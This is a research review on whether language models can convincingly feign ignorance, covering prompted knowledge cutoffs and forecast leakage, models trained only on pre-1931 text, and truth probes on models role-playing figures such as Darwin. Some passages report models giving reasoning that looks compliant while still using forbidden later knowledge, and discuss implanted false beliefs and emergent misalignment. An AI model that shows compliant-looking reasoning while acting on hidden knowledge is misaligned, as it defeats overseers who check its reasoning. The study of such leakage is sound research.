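GPT-4o's starting score on the causal questions was 50.5%, whereas Gao and colleagues reported 14.4% for the same model and instruction. The two tests differ in how questions were selected, presented and scored. Gao and colleagues kept a question if at least one of three other models could answer it normally, and counted a success when the cutoff changed the model's answer. A model that had never learned of the Olympic delay would answer 2020 with or without the cutoff, which would count as a failure. Asai and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only questions that every model they tested could answer correctly without a cutoff.

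They also offered four options, while Gao and colleagues describe offering two. If any option except the up-to-date answer counts as correct, GPT-4o's starting score rises to 56.7%, still below the 75% expected from random guessing. These differences may not fully explain the change in scores, because GPT-4o's score on direct facts moved the other way, from 85.5% in the earlier study to 64.7% in the later one. Comparing prompts within one study is therefore safer than comparing scores between the two.

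### Forecasting events the model has already read about

Multiple-choice questions show whether the model's answer changes, but a forecast can draw on later knowledge without revealing any particular fact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured this with 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website for forecasting world events. They divided the questions into 201 whose outcomes all nine of their models should have seen in training and 276 whose outcomes none should have seen. They told the models to use nothing from after 1 January 2023, before any of the questions had been settled.

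They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

*B* = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the probability that the forecaster gives to "yes", and *y* is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023. Finland joined, so the score was (1 − 1)² = 0. The model also gave a 67% probability that a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. No country signed that month, so the score was (0.67 − 0)² = 0.449.

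Gemini had very likely read about Finland in training, but it could not have read about June 2025. If a cutoff instruction worked perfectly, a model should forecast outcomes it had seen in training about as well as outcomes it had not, provided the questions were equally hard. Without the instruction, the models did much better on outcomes they had seen. The instruction closed 48% of this gap.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and international affairs. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy coverage of elections and wars makes knowledge of them harder to suppress than knowledge of a company's results.

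When the researchers asked for reasoning as well as a forecast, an automatic check found no information from after the cutoff in more than 98% of the replies about outcomes the models had seen. People who reviewed 36 replies agreed with the automatic check 94% of the time. But the forecasts were still better than they should have been without later information. The NATO forecast is one of the few that openly used such information. Its reasoning mentions that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had approved the new member, which they did in March 2023.

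A more typical reply concerned whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that such ceasefires are rare and suggested 10–20% as a starting point, but forecast 4%. There was no ceasefire, so the low forecast scored very well. A careful forecaster might also have gone below 10%, and this reply alone doesn't prove that the model used the outcome. The leakage is visible only across many forecasts, and checking the reasoning is a poor way to find it.

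### Whether the later questions were harder

To check whether the models did worse on the unseen outcomes because those questions were harder, Li and colleagues looked at people's forecasts on Metaculus, using only those from each question's first two weeks. People scored 0.232 on the questions whose outcomes the models had seen and 0.243 on the others, a difference of 0.011. The paper compares this with a difference of 0.13 for the models, which seems to be the gap without a cutoff instruction. With the instruction, the gaps reported elsewhere in the paper average about 0.07, still more than six times the difference for people.

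This check does not account for how far ahead the models had to forecast. People made their forecasts with that week's news, but the models were supposed to know nothing after the start of 2023. Even for a model that kept to this limit perfectly, events in 2025 would be harder to predict than events later in 2023, because they are further from the cutoff. Part of the remaining 52% could therefore be due to the longer time gap rather than leakage.

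Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, so it had not seen the outcomes of questions from the last three months of 2024, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had. DeepSeek did better on these questions, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better). On outcomes that neither model had seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21, so its lead on the late-2024 questions doesn't simply reflect better forecasting.

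Each model's scores also worsened sharply after its own training data ended, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. If the questions had simply become harder at some point, both models should have got worse at the same time. Two models are a small sample, but difficulty alone can't explain these results. The paper gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. If the earlier date is right, the model's training data didn't include some of the outcomes, and the comparison understates the leakage. DeepSeek may also have benefited from general knowledge of late 2024 news rather than knowledge of each outcome, but it was supposed to ignore that as well.

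In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested for leakage without comparing different questions. They gave a model a few economic statistics from May 2005, told it that the date was 15 May 2005 and forbade it to use any other knowledge from after May 2002. The model had to forecast the US central bank's interest rate a year later. They then repeated the request with the same statistics and cutoff, but changed the stated current date to well after the model's release. A model that used only the statistics and its knowledge up to 2002 should give about the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did.

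The paper's example makes leakage plausible, although a person from 2002 might also forecast differently for a distant year, expecting the economy to have changed. In the example, Kimi K2 justified its forecast entirely from interest rates in the 1990s but chose 5.0%, exactly the rate in May 2006. This could be luck, like the 4% ceasefire forecast.

### Why reasoning helps with the Olympics more than with forecasts

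The reasoning models that did well on questions like the one about Tokyo looked worse than the other models in the forecasting study. With the cutoff instruction, the average gap between seen and unseen outcomes was 0.086 for three reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six. When the prompt also asked for written reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067.

These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Careful reasoning helps a model work out that the Olympics were due in 2020 from facts it is allowed to use. It can't work out a forecast in the same way, because it has to estimate the probability it would have given without knowing the outcome, and there are respectable arguments for both 4% and 15%. A model that knows there was no ceasefire can easily settle on the arguments for the lower figure, so more reasoning may only produce a better justification for it.

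Li and colleagues blame reinforcement learning, which in their view rewards a model both for reaching the right answer and for producing reasoning that looks compliant. They may be right, but their comparison is too weak to establish this. It includes only three reasoning models, and two of the six models classed as having no special reasoning training are gpt-oss models, which OpenAI did train to reason. A model that remembers more outcomes can also leak more, so it would be fairer to compare the share of the gap that the instruction closed in each group. In the tests on simulated pupils, extra reasoning effort made little consistent difference to leakage.

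Training to reason also differs from an instruction to think step by step, which lowered GPT-4o's success on the causal questions. Both may lead a model to produce the later event in its reasoning. A model trained to check its own work may then identify the event as off limits, while GPT-4o tends to use it anyway. When Asai and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b the step-by-step instruction, its success rate on the causal questions hardly changed, from 61.6% to 61.2%.

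### Models that never read about the later world

Researchers can train a new model on old text instead of telling a modern one to ignore the past century. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a modern twin on web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

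One test measured talkie's surprisal, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In a similar test on events from 1700 to 2025, *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of rise in talkie and other models trained on old text, but not in a modern Llama model. Surprisal is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on a model's statements about its own knowledge.

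A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may answer without acknowledging the gap. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a small model on texts from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". Darwin might similarly have guessed that DNA was a learned society. The model built its explanation from the concepts it had, whereas modern models told that their knowledge ends at an earlier date often respond that they have no information.

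When asked to describe the world in 2026, talkie predicted steamships that would cross from London to New York in ten days, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026*. The fastest liners of 1929 already crossed the Atlantic in under five days. So talkie is not much like a person living in 1930, who would have known this. Its training text covers a long period, and the model seems to mix older expectations with newer ones.

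A model trained on old text can work with things it has never read about if the prompt explains them. Levine and colleagues gave talkie examples of programs in Python, a language invented about 60 years after talkie's training data ended. When they showed it a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. It solved only very simple problems like this one, and far fewer than comparable modern models.

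Comparing talkie with its modern twin helps separate the effect of missing facts from general weakness. On tests of language and number skills, talkie did about as well as its twin, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the rest comes from errors in the machine transcription of old pages and from the subjects those pages cover. So talkie lacks more than the facts of the past century, which makes it an imperfect stand-in for a modern model with an earlier cutoff.

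### How later facts get in

Even a model built without knowledge of later events can contain some. An earlier, smaller version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and could list the laws he signed. The larger version has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet The Decoder reports that talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely. The model seems to have some later information but not to draw conclusions from it.

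These facts get in through errors in the collection. A library may record the wrong date for a modern book, or an old book may come with a new introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, which they had tried to limit to text from before 1914. One leak gave it information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because their sources included the journal of the House of Representatives. The catalogue dated the journal to 1789, the year it began, so volumes from the twentieth century passed the filter.

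Luo and colleagues asked the conversational version of talkie about 719 events from before its cutoff and 1,025 from after it. It gave some correct information beyond what was in the question for 53.3% of the earlier events but only 0.9% of the later ones. It never gave both that information and the right year for a later event. No prompted cutoff in the studies by Gao, Asai and Li limited knowledge of later events nearly as well, although those studies used different questions.

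Post-training can also introduce modern influence. To teach talkie to hold a conversation, Levine and colleagues used examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies. After this training, the smaller version answered in lists, like a modern web article. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent such effects by building every reply in their training examples from words in a historical source, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

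### Pretended and real ignorance on the same questions

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) show in *Reading or Remembering?* that a model can score better than chance on questions whose answers it cannot know. They gave models only a date and asked whether the US economy had grown by more than 2% in that quarter. They then measured how often a model ranked a strong quarter above a weak one, which guessing would achieve half the time. A model whose training data ended in 2011 did so 60% of the time for quarters from 2012 to 2024. It may associate certain dates with growth in a way that happened to match what occurred.

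A modern model that scores 60% under a prompted cutoff has therefore not necessarily used later knowledge. A fair test compares its score with that of a model that lacks this knowledge, on the same questions. Researchers now have series of such models. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes one in which each model is trained on text up to the end of a different year. These models have fewer than two billion parameters, so they are much weaker than the models people want to use for forecasting.

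*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison so far between models trained on old text and leading models that only receive instructions. Its test has 866 questions drawn from texts published between 1831 and 1930. One asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, from the point of view of a 1924 radio textbook. This antenna did not exist until the 1940s, so the right reply is "insufficient information", which the prompt advised the models to give whenever nobody at the time could have answered.

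Questions of this kind make up 62 of the 234 in the part of the test on knowledge and inference. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% on that part, so it must have answered at least about 85% of those 62 correctly, even if all its mistakes were among them. The conversational version of talkie scored only 22.6%, probably because it follows instructions poorly, since it can hardly have failed by knowing too much. In conversation, then, a capable model that pretends not to know something can seem more convincingly ignorant than a weak model that really doesn't know it.

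The ranking changed when the researchers measured which of several answers a model assigned the highest probability, instead of asking it to write one. On the same part of the test, the basic version of talkie, which has no conversational training, chose correctly 44.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for its modern twin. This is the fairest comparison of the two kinds of training, because the twins differ in little except the text they were trained on. The researchers couldn't measure GPT-6 Astra this way because OpenAI doesn't release the model itself.

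GPT-6 Astra also did less well at writing passages in the voice of the period, scoring 71.4 on a scale where real historical passages average 90. The researchers found that leading models tend to exaggerate old-fashioned mannerisms, for example by adding "thee" and "thou" where writers of the time would not have used them.

Later knowledge can also shape such passages without being stated. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write as an American army engineer in 1861, when it was still unclear whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. It replied that both would remain in use "until rifled technology matures further". No single word is anachronistic, but the reply seems to reflect knowledge that rifled guns eventually prevailed.

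*Chronologic* does not test this kind of leakage separately, but researchers could do so with talkie and a modern model told that its knowledge ends in 1930. They could ask both how many Summer Olympics will take place from 1932 to 1948. Someone in 1930 would count every fourth year and answer five. The true number is three, because the Second World War prevented the 1940 and 1944 Games.

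## What happens inside the model when it plays a historical figure

Questions like the one about the Summer Olympics reveal later knowledge only once it has affected an answer. Researchers can use a truth probe to look for it earlier, in the activations the model computes while reading a statement. Bai and colleagues used other probes to determine whether a role was dead. Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes to test whether a model playing Darwin comes to represent Darwin's mistakes as true or merely repeats them.

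The researchers mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the main tests on the much smaller Qwen3 8B. The models played ten real people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five typical figures of a period, such as a Renaissance adviser and a 1930s radio engineer. The typical figures help show that the results don't depend on the details of one person's life.

### Mistakes Darwin made and mistakes he would have rejected

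For each role, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several kinds of statements, 120 of each kind. Half concerned the person's own field and half general knowledge of the period. In a forum post about the paper, Sturgeon and colleagues give an example of each of the four main kinds for Darwin.

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
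| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of falsehood. A model that tracks only whether statements are true should treat both kinds alike, even when it plays Darwin.

Another group contains modern truths that the person could not have known. Some of these are hard to distinguish from the truths he would have rejected. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, 30 years after Darwin died, so Darwin never had the chance to reject it.

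### How a truth probe produces a score

Each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B produces its own list of numbers for every word or word fragment. To build a probe, the researchers choose one layer and collect its numbers at the end of each training statement. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones:

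*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. If the score *s* is above zero, the probe classifies the statement as true. As the forum post *Still no lie detector for LLMs* explains, the probe has access only to the model's internal numbers. If it sorts new statements correctly, the information it uses must be present in the activations.

Raw scores are hard to interpret because merely putting a statement into the format of a chat shifts them. For some comparisons, the researchers therefore convert them to a scale on which 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones:

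*c* = (*s* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

*F* and *T* are the average raw scores of the false and true statements. If these are −6 and 8, a statement with a raw score of 1 lies halfway between them, at 0.5 on the scale. Raising its raw score by 0.7 would move it up the scale by only 0.05.

### Four ways to give a model the role

The simplest method was a system prompt like the one for Darwin. The researchers also tried biographical examples. They gave the model up to 32 questions with first-person answers that described the person's life without giving the name, so the model had to work out who was speaking. Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

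The other two methods change the weights. Fine-tuning on in-character answers used 300 replies that Claude Sonnet 4 had written as the person. Open Character Training, a deeper method, starts from a short description of the person's voice and worldview. Another model writes replies that follow this description, and Llama learns to prefer them to its own out-of-character replies. Llama then trains on descriptions of itself written as the character. Because training can change how a model represents truth, the researchers fitted new probes to the trained models. They also kept the persona prompt in place when testing these models.

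To check that each model had adopted its role, the researchers asked it five questions about its identity, such as its name, birthplace and occupation, five times each. All the replies fitted the role with the system prompt, compared with 98.4% after fine-tuning and 50.4% with 32 biographical examples. With the examples, the rate was 80–100% for the more famous people and zero for some obscure ones.

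A perfect score here is a modest achievement because the prompt supplies several of the answers. The researchers also asked open questions, such as what the person would do as ruler of the world, and had Claude Opus 4.6 rate how well the replies suited the character. Llama scored 5.3 out of 100 with no role, 59.0 with the system prompt and 86.8 after fine-tuning. The prompted model therefore identified itself as Darwin but only partly adopted his outlook. Neither set of questions covered anything the person could not have known.

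### Whether the role stands by its beliefs

The researchers also tested how firmly a model held to the role's mistakes. They adapted two tests from a framework that Slocum and colleagues describe on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. In that framework, a belief is deep if the model applies it in related contexts, keeps it under pressure and represents it internally much as it represents genuine knowledge.

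In the pressure test, the researchers inserted a claim, such as the one about the aether, into the conversation as something the model had already said in the role. The user then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other test, the user asked a question whose answer should depend on the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the model defended the claim in the first test and whether it reasoned from the claim in the second.

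After fine-tuning on in-character answers, Llama defended 14.2% of the role's false beliefs and reasoned from 34.5% of them. These falsehoods moved only 0.05 along the scale from false to true, from about 0.38 to 0.43, while truths that people of the period accepted stood at 0.86. After character training, Llama defended 62.3% of the false beliefs and reasoned from 70.1%. In emergent misalignment, training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model broadly malicious. By comparison, this moved falsehoods about historical atrocities 0.28 along the scale, and the model defended 56% of its false claims.

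The paper reports a lift of 0.124 for character training and 0.05 for fine-tuning, but these figures don't measure the same thing. Its later analysis shows that 0.124 is the difference between how far accepted and rejected falsehoods moved. For Qwen, the paper gives this difference for both methods, 0.047 after fine-tuning and 0.089 after character training. Character training seems to have had roughly twice the effect, but it still left the role's mistakes well short of the truths.

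The size of the difference is also uncertain. For Llama at layer 56, it is 0.04 with the original probe, 0.20 with a probe fitted to the trained model, and 0.39 with the original probe on a new scale. All three values are positive, so the sign of the difference is more reliable than any one value.

More training of the same kind does not seem to make a role's beliefs firmer. Llama defended under 4% of Ada Lovelace's false beliefs after training on either 4,000 or 7,049 answers in her voice. This test covered only one person and used gentler training settings, so it doesn't rule out that the number of examples sometimes matters.

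A model that plays its role well may also defend its claims less often. When challenged on the aether, the fine-tuned Darwin replied, "I confess I am no physicist," and said that he should not have spoken with such certainty. Dropping the claim was in character, because the prompt describes Darwin as modest and inclined to hedge. The challenge was also odd, since few experts in 1882 doubted the aether. A better challenge would give a reason for doubt that Darwin could have understood.

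After character training, the models almost never defended falsehoods that the historical figure would have rejected, so the training did not simply make them stubborn. The paper shows the rates for a system prompt alone only in charts, but Sturgeon and colleagues say that models defended the role's beliefs more often as the methods became heavier. The rate for prompting was therefore presumably no higher than the 14.2% for fine-tuning.

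### A falsehood that loses less ground

Sturgeon and colleagues report that system prompting "protects" the falsehoods a person believed, by 0.86 points at layer 56, and that this held for all 15 roles. Yet the model still represented those falsehoods as false. The layer 30 results, broken down by kind of statement, help explain how both can be true. They show how far Llama's average raw score changed from its score with no role.

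| Kind of statement | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| False, but accepted at the time | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| False, and rejected at the time | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| True, and accepted at the time | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| True, but unknown at the time | −1.73 | −1.18 |
| Simple truths of any period | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| Obvious falsehoods | −1.99 | −2.11 |

Every score fell, so "protection" means only that the scores for Darwin's own mistakes fell less. Suppose the statements about the aether and the orbiting Sun both start at −1. With average changes, the prompt would lower the aether statement to −1.91 and the Sun statement to −2.88. The aether statement would then score 0.97 points higher than the Sun statement, even though it would be further from "true" than before the prompt.

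The general fall in scores is probably weak evidence about belief. Scores fell furthest for simple truths that no Victorian doubted, such as that the Sun is larger than the Moon. Adding text before a statement may shift the scores much as the chat format does. The researchers therefore compare kinds of statement instead of relying on the scores themselves.

A gap of 0.86 points is also small compared with the distance from false to true. For character training, the paper gives the gap from the original probe both as 0.56 raw points and as about 0.04 of that distance. If both figures describe the same readings, 0.86 points is about 0.06 of the distance. So when a model prompted to play Darwin asserts that light travels through the aether, it still represents the claim as false, by nearly as much as before.

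### Modern facts that the person could not know

The modern truths are the most direct test of ignorance, as opposed to false belief. With the system prompt, their average score fell by 1.73 points, compared with 1.61 for truths accepted in the period. This 0.12-point difference is small compared with the 0.97-point gap between the two kinds of falsehood. With 32 biographical examples, modern truths fell by 1.32 points, less than the 1.84 for period truths. These results don't suggest that playing Darwin makes a model represent the structure of DNA as less true than natural selection.

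The published breakdown of modern and period truths is weak evidence, however, because all its figures come from layer 30, where the probe could not reliably tell true from false in a chat. The researchers trained the probe on plain text and then tested it on text in a chat format. It ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

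Even a reliable probe of this kind would not measure ignorance directly. It has a direction for true and a direction for false, but none for never having heard of the subject. Somebody who doesn't know what DNA is can't say whether it has two strands or three. If the role removed that knowledge, the scores of true and false statements should converge until the probe could no longer separate them. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote both modern truths and modern falsehoods, but their breakdown omits the falsehoods, so the paper does not report the result that would be most informative about knowledge limits.

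If playing Darwin made the model treat continental drift as false, readings for truths his period would have rejected should have fallen relative to those for truths he accepted. They did not do so significantly under prompting, biographical examples or fine-tuning. These readings also come from layer 30.

Character training had a clearer effect. The probe fitted to Llama after this training gave rejected truths lower scores, and the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. But these denials don't reproduce a historical figure's ignorance either. Darwin, for example, had never heard of DNA, so he could not have denied that it is a double helix.

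The results for prompting fit both the leaks found in other experiments and the earlier finding that models trained to withhold a fact were on course to state it until their last layer. But Sturgeon and colleagues did not measure how often the models revealed modern knowledge when prompted to play a role, so the link between the probe's readings and leaks is an inference.

### Whether the probe measures truth or plausibility

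Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how plausible or likely a statement is. This could explain much of the gap between the two kinds of falsehood. A conversation with a Victorian naturalist is more likely to include a remark about the aether than a remark that the Sun orbits the Earth. A probe that partly measures likelihood would score the aether remark higher in that setting, even if the model's representation of the truth hadn't changed.

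The controls for the biographical examples give this some support on Llama. A person's own biography produced a gap of 0.88 points at layer 30, facts from other people's biographies produced 0.67, and encyclopedia facts about subjects such as Antarctica produced about 0.33. Much of the gap therefore appeared without the matching biography. The Qwen results are evidence against this, because only the matching biography produced a positive gap. These controls replaced the biographical examples, so they don't show how much of the 0.86 gap under a system prompt comes from the role and how much comes from a setting in the past.

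The two sets of falsehoods may also differ in ways other than whether Darwin would have accepted them. The researchers asked for superseded theories and common misconceptions for the set he would have accepted, but also allowed invented historical events in the set he would have rejected. They kept the topics similar, but an invented event and an abandoned theory are different kinds of error, and a role might affect them differently.

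However, the researchers also trained a separate probe to distinguish accepted from rejected falsehoods. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth probe's. If this result reflects what the probe was meant to detect, the model represents what is true separately from what a person of the period would accept. It could then play Darwin by using its information about what such a person would accept and leaving its information about what is true alone. But this probe, too, could simply have learned to tell old theories from invented events.

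Fine-tuned models were also more likely to defend a false belief if its probe score was higher. The correlation was only 0.21, so the scores account for about 4% of the variation in whether a model defended a claim. But it held in 14 of the 15 roles, which would be hard to explain if the scores were pure noise.

The choice of layer affects the results a good deal. The data page for an earlier version, *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), gives gaps for Qwen at layer 20 of 2.07 points under prompting and 0.55 after fine-tuning. In the later version, which uses layer 24 and the scale from false to true, the gap is smaller under prompting (0.033) than after fine-tuning (0.089). The sizes aren't comparable across versions because the scales differ, but since the order reverses, the Qwen results don't firmly establish which method has the deeper effect.

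Both models are also old by now, and outside researchers can't fit probes to closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Conversations that reverse the readings

A role can change a probe's readings much more than Sturgeon and colleagues found. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. They gave it yes-or-no questions, each with an answer, and trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the word "Yes" or "No".

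The researchers first showed that such probes can mislead. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The probe's readings then reversed, so that wrong answers to ordinary science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, scored as factual. The model's knowledge of science had presumably not changed. The probe had apparently learned to recognise the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To prevent this, the researchers added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data.

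Even the improved probe gave reversed readings after some conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it began by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The probe then scored right answers about the subject of the conversation as false and wrong ones as true, while its scores for answers to general science questions stayed roughly the same. The effect was similar whether Gemma had written its side of the conversation or the researchers had supplied another model's words. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

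One likely reason for the contrast is that the conversations dealt with the same claims that the probe then tested. Darwin's system prompt does not mention the aether, and no conversation about it came before the reading. A model that had spent several turns defending the aether might give a different result. The position of the statement may also matter, but it is unlikely to explain the difference alone. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's turn, as something said to Darwin, and they report much the same results with the statements in the model's own turn.

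Lampinen and colleagues think their results may reflect a role that the conversation suggests to the model. If so, the role changed how the model represented a few claims but left its general knowledge in place. Playing Darwin convincingly would require a much broader change, because the model would have to set aside more than a century of science that the conversation hasn't mentioned.

### Prompting a role and training one in

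On Llama, fine-tuning added little to the effect of the system prompt. The gap between accepted and rejected falsehoods was 0.86 points with the prompt alone and 0.93 with both. This agrees with *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues), which found that a two-sentence system prompt makes a model adopt a role at least as deeply as fine-tuning does. The paper limits this claim to models that adopt roles readily, including Llama 3.3 70B.

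A reader on the forum where they posted this was "quite skeptical" and pointed to earlier research in which prompting and training differed a lot once users tried to break the role. The reader asked whether model size might be the reason, since a model with 70 billion parameters may follow system prompts much better than one with eight billion. The later results for Qwen3 8B would fit that explanation, since prompting produced a positive gap in only nine of its 15 roles, while fine-tuning did so in 14. But this is only weak evidence, because Qwen's results changed so much with the layer.

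The kind of training clearly affects behaviour. Fine-tuning on in-character answers mostly teaches a model how the person talks, which the prompt had already partly achieved. Character training also makes the model prefer the person's replies to its own and describe itself as that person, and it raised the share of beliefs that Llama defended from 14.2% to 62.3%. Sturgeon and colleagues hypothesise that prompting and fine-tuning retrieve a character the model already contains, in line with the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. However, the probe results would look much the same if the model were merely following an instruction to talk like Darwin.

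Berczi, who helped develop the method of biographical examples, similarly wrote in a forum reply that models realise the user wants them to adopt a persona and try to infer which one, so the result is "largely role-play". Fine-tuning may differ only in whether the model is "aware" that it is playing a character, which none of the probes described here tests.

Training can also tie a false belief to one role. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on documents stating that Qwen3 believes something false. The model then acted as if it held the belief only when its system prompt called it Qwen3. A model given character training as Darwin might likewise believe in the aether only when its system prompt calls it Darwin. That would be useful to someone who wants to talk to Darwin and then get ordinary help from the same model.

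Even so, the trained models may only be better actors. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, another forum post, argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is playing a believer. A good enough actor would both defend the aether under pressure and reason from it. The post suggests testing harmful beliefs, because a model might refuse to pretend to hold those. This would be a slight improvement at best, and it wouldn't help with Darwin, because a model has no reason to refuse to play a man who believes in the aether.

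## What the cases imply for the view of models as role-simulators

A model that defends the aether when challenged may believe in it, or may only be playing a character who does. On the role-simulator view, a simulated Darwin can be ignorant of DNA even though the model playing him is not. Whether the view is undermined when the model's knowledge leaks into a character's answers therefore depends on whether it attributes the character's knowledge to the character or to the model.

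### Characters and the system behind them

Janus, a pseudonymous writer, set out an early version of this view in *Simulators*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2022. The essay compares a language model to the laws of physics, which determine how a stone falls but are not a stone. Similarly, the model determines how a text continues but is not any of the people in it. Janus calls the model a simulator and the people it produces simulacra.

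If models simulate roles, it makes little sense to ask whether a model knows a fact without saying which role it is playing. Janus retells a story about a user who got a stupid answer from a GPT model, asked how a super-smart AI would answer, and got a smart one. Expert roles are meant to improve answers in the same way, and a toddler role should make them worse. In later models, expert roles have not reliably raised accuracy, and toddler roles have lowered it only sometimes.

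Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) adopt Janus's terms in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They write that the simulator has at least the combined capacities of its characters, so it must contain whatever any of them could tell us. But they deny that the simulator has beliefs, because only a character can seem to believe something. They describe the model as "role-play all the way down", with no true voice behind its characters.

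Shanahan and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which says that France are the champions. They describe the model as playing a helpful, knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. The character lacks the information about Argentina's win because the model lacks it too. A model playing Darwin is a harder case, because the model has information about DNA that Darwin lacked.

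They also compare role-play to a game of twenty questions. A model asked to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever choosing an object, so it may name a different object if the user regenerates the last reply. A model told to be a layperson may likewise not have settled what the layperson knows until it starts answering. This would explain why GPT-4o, playing Shakespeare, usually refused to say who taught Beth Harmon chess if it had first denied knowing her, but rarely refused otherwise.

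In the persona selection model, the system is more like an author. Marks and colleagues give the example of a short story, partly written by a version of Claude without post-training, in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To write this, the system has to represent both David's plan and Linda's ignorance of it. The Assistant is the character that post-training refines, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it can explain. The possibilities range from a neutral engine that runs characters to a system that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask.

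### Four readings of a role's ignorance

A persona prompt could make a model seem ignorant in at least four ways. On the retrieval reading, the role governs which knowledge the model uses at all. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* gives a formula for human conversation that captures this idea:

*p*(*u* | *c*) = ∫ *p*(*u* | *c*, *z*) *p*(*z* | *c*) d*z*

Here *c* is the conversation so far, *u* is the next remark, and *z* is the speaker's state, including beliefs and goals. To predict the next remark, one weights what each possible speaker would say by how likely that speaker is, then adds the results. The paper argues that pretraining pushes a model towards this weighted sum. If the prompt leaves only speakers who have never heard of DNA, the next remark shouldn't draw on knowledge of it.

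The retrieval reading predicts that a model playing a layperson will score no better on an exam than real laypeople, even without being told to make mistakes. Its forecasts should show no trace of later events, and a truth probe should fail to separate true statements about DNA from false ones. Two runs could still differ, because "You are a layperson" fits many people who know different things, but the average across runs should be realistic.

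On the author reading, the model can still access the fact, and something like an author decides whether the character knows it, so the probe should work as usual. A skilled author would keep the character within his limits even under indirect questions, but a careless one would let him reveal things he shouldn't know wherever a limit is easy to overlook. The careless author would do better if told to check what the character knows before writing.

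On the assistant reading, the model is still a helpful assistant trained to be right, and it treats the persona prompt as a request to seem limited. We would expect it to show only the ignorance explicitly required by the prompt and to be correct about everything else. On the stereotype reading, the model reproduces how people in the assigned role usually talk in its training text. It would then probably imitate their hesitation and best-known mistakes, but not knowledge limits that few texts describe.

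The table shows how each of these readings explains each main finding, or what the reading would have predicted instead.

| Finding | Retrieval | Author | Assistant | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models playing toddlers often keep their exam accuracy | Scores should fall to chance | The author writes toddlers badly | The prompt doesn't clearly demand errors | Few texts show toddlers sitting exams |
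| Models expect little of a layman but answer as well as before | Scores should fall too | The author describes him better than he writes him | Only the forecast asks about his limits | Laymen have a reputation for ignorance |
| Simulated children make textbook mistakes, but crowds know exact facts | The crowds should err too | The author should vary the crowd's answers | A surname implies no limit | Only the children's mistakes are well known |
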